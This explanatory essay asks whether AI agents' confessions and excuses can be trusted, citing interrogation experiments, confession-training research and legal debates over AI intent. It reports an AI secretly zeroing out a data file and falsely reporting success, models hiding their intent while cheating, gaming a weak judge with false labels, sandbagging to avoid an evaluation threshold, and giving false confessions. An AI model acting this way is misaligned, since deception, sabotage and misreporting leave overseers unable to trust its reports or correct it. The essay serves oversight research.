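The Intercept (2026) reports an experiment by Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who tried to make ChatGPT confess to hacking his email and texting his contacts, which it could not have done. He used the Reid technique, a confrontational police interrogation method that starts from an accusation. When threats and bargaining failed, Heaton falsely told ChatGPT that a named OpenAI employee had found a flaw in its code that made the hack possible. Finally, he offered to draft a confession, and ChatGPT endorsed a version that said OpenAI's investigation had found it responsible and that it accepted this conclusion.

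In the signed statement, ChatGPT accepted somebody else's finding without claiming to remember the act. That would have been reasonable if OpenAI had investigated, but an overseer who saw only the statement could easily mistake it for a confession. People under pressure also accept false accusations, and about 29% of people cleared by DNA evidence had falsely confessed.

Some models falsely confess without any pressure. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, about four bad habits that nobody had trained into it, such as making up citations. It wrongly admitted to each habit on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most one. Llama also said yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret one, so its answers weren't reports of a settled belief.

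Even a low rate of false admissions makes an admission much weaker evidence of cheating. If innocent coding agents admitted to cheating in 20% of cases, about Llama's rate, 180 innocent agents would confess alongside the 20 guilty ones. The chance that an agent had cheated, given that it confessed, would be 10%, the same as before anyone asked. At the highest Qwen rate, 2.5%, that chance would be about 47%. These rates come from models answering questions about their general habits, so an agent accused over three particular files might confess more or less often.

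A false admission can also bias the rest of an investigation. A review led by Kassin (2025) describes how confessions corrupt other evidence, and The Intercept mentions studies in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a match after learning that a suspect had confessed. Similarly, an overseer who has read "I was hiding the failures" may interpret ordinary log lines as signs of a cover-up.

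The better admissions include details that can be checked. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to one of the experiments it was running for a fictional AI project. It secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment would run normally but have no effect, and then reported success. The project leader, Maya, asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any local changes. Gemini then named the file it had created and said it contained zeros. Later it said that it "actively hid" what it had done and had disclosed it only because her questions left no room for omission.

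Anyone could open that file. Gemini's admission about its motive also had earlier support, because it had written in its reasoning, before it was questioned, that the key was to "intervene subtly". ChatGPT's confession had no such support. Maya also helped by asking about facts without suggesting a motive. An overseer should likewise ask the coding agent, "Which tests existed when you started, and which of them ran at the end?" before asking whether it was hiding a bug, and should keep looking even after it says yes.

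### What happens when excuses work

If an agent's stated reasons decide how its actions are judged, training can favour convincing excuses. Developers have agents attempt tasks, score the results and strengthen whatever led to high scores. Suppose an agent loses points whenever a reviewer thinks it had no good reason to delete a test. It can avoid the penalty by repairing the code, which may be hard, or by writing a more convincing reason, which takes a sentence. If the score depends only on the reviewer's verdict, both methods earn the same score, and the agent will come across the easier one more often, without having to plan it.

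In the invented example, such training would raise the share of guilty agents that give a benign explanation from 80% towards the 99% found among innocent agents. If it reached 99%, the chance of cheating would stay at 10% whichever answer the agent gave, so the policy of believing good explanations would have made them useless as evidence.

Punishing bad explanations can have a similar result. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a model penalized heavily enough for reasoning about cheating learned to hide its intent while continuing to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

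OpenAI has since tried rewarding candour directly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubtful judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. An agent that deleted tests to get a clean result would keep any reward for that result and receive more for admitting what it did.

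A model might try to deceive the confession judge as well. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually easier than deception. On a hard programming problem, a real solution might have a 10% chance of passing and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick is more likely to be rewarded. Suppose a lie in the confession would also get past the judge half the time. A model that used a trick can point to exactly what it did, and if the judge accepts that account more than half the time, telling the truth is more likely to be rewarded than lying.

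An OpenAI experiment gives this argument some support. A model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model judged the results. The first model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which counted badly, often accepted the labels. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures. Yet the first model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of its failures. The judge can easily check a specific admission about word counts, but a motive is much harder to check.

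In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. OpenAI attributes most of the misses to real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake and so couldn't confess it.

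Confessions seem to be weak at revealing a model's motives. Barak and colleagues report that, on a test of sandbagging, confessions became worse with training. In this test, the model learned that a score above 50% would prevent its release. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues also point out that a confession may cover only what somebody thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought can reveal something nobody was looking for.

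Harris may have named Williamson in the hope of a shorter sentence, so by the reasoning in *Williamson*, an admission that earns a reward is suspect. Confession training relies on the judge to keep false admissions from earning a reward, so it works only as well as the judge can recognize them. The method also protects the model only during training. If companies later dropped the models that confessed most, they could bring back the incentive to stay silent.

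### Standards that ignore intent

Assigning responsibility for damage raises a different problem, because a law that depends on intention may not apply when a program does the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability by using AI for work that people used to do. They propose two remedies that the law already uses for people and corporations. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to hold the people who design, maintain and use it to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, that is never lower than the standard for a person doing the same job.

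When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to someone, Ayres and Balkin would therefore compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. They would ask whether its makers had chosen the training material carefully, tested the model and added reasonable filters. A warning to users wouldn't excuse a careless design. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold access, each company's duty would depend on its role.

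In a case about the deleted tests, a court would ask whether the company that built the tool should have stopped it from deleting tests without permission, and whether the user's employer should have checked the changes before releasing the program. The court wouldn't have to decide whether the agent believed the tests were obsolete. Similarly, the courts that judged chatbots' statements by how a reasonable reader would understand them didn't have to decide what the chatbots meant.

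Ayres and Balkin accept that a speaker's actual state of mind sometimes matters in law, as in *Counterman*, but they think the best reason for considering it, protecting human liberty, doesn't apply to today's programs. They also assert that current AI lacks intentions in the human sense. Their proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because a company can owe reasonable care for an agent whether or not the agent intends anything.

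The argument on the other side is that a fair diagnosis and a correct repair require knowing how the model understood its situation. A presumption of intent would get the diagnosis wrong in the cases where the diagnosis matters. The statement "all tests pass" will foreseeably mislead a user, so the law would presume that the agent meant to mislead, even if it was confused. That does no harm when the only question is who pays, but an engineer who believed it would look for a cause of deception instead of a cause of confusion. A fair division of blame between companies can also depend on the agent's understanding. If the operator's instructions said never to finish with failing tests, and the agent deleted the tests because it took this literally, the operator should probably bear more of the blame than the developer.

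Cooney and colleagues describe a similar division over what lie detectors are for. The weak hope, as they call it, is that detectors will help prevent harm by catching harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. This matters because a model might have harmful goals without being aware enough of them to report them honestly. The strong hope is that detectors could establish a model's beliefs with confidence. A single dangerous action can look like a mistake that won't happen again, but evidence that the model had a harmful goal would give overseers more reason to expect a second attempt. Overseers would most like to know the model's beliefs before returning an agent to service, but the detectors' results show that the strong hope is still far off.

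Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a position between the two. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, and they would apply these separately to each legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Under an approach like this, the deletion might count as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, just as it might for different oversight decisions.

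Objective standards and the search for intent may conflict less than they seem to. A developer that owes its users reasonable care has to prevent the next deletion, and it can't choose a fix without some idea of what caused the last deletion. Suppose it accepted the agent's explanation that the tests were "obsolete", gave the agent better documentation and put it back to work. If the agent then deleted more failing tests, a court could reasonably ask why the developer hadn't rerun the agent first. The developer's duty would include finding out what the agent was doing, and believing the agent's explanation would not be enough to meet that duty.
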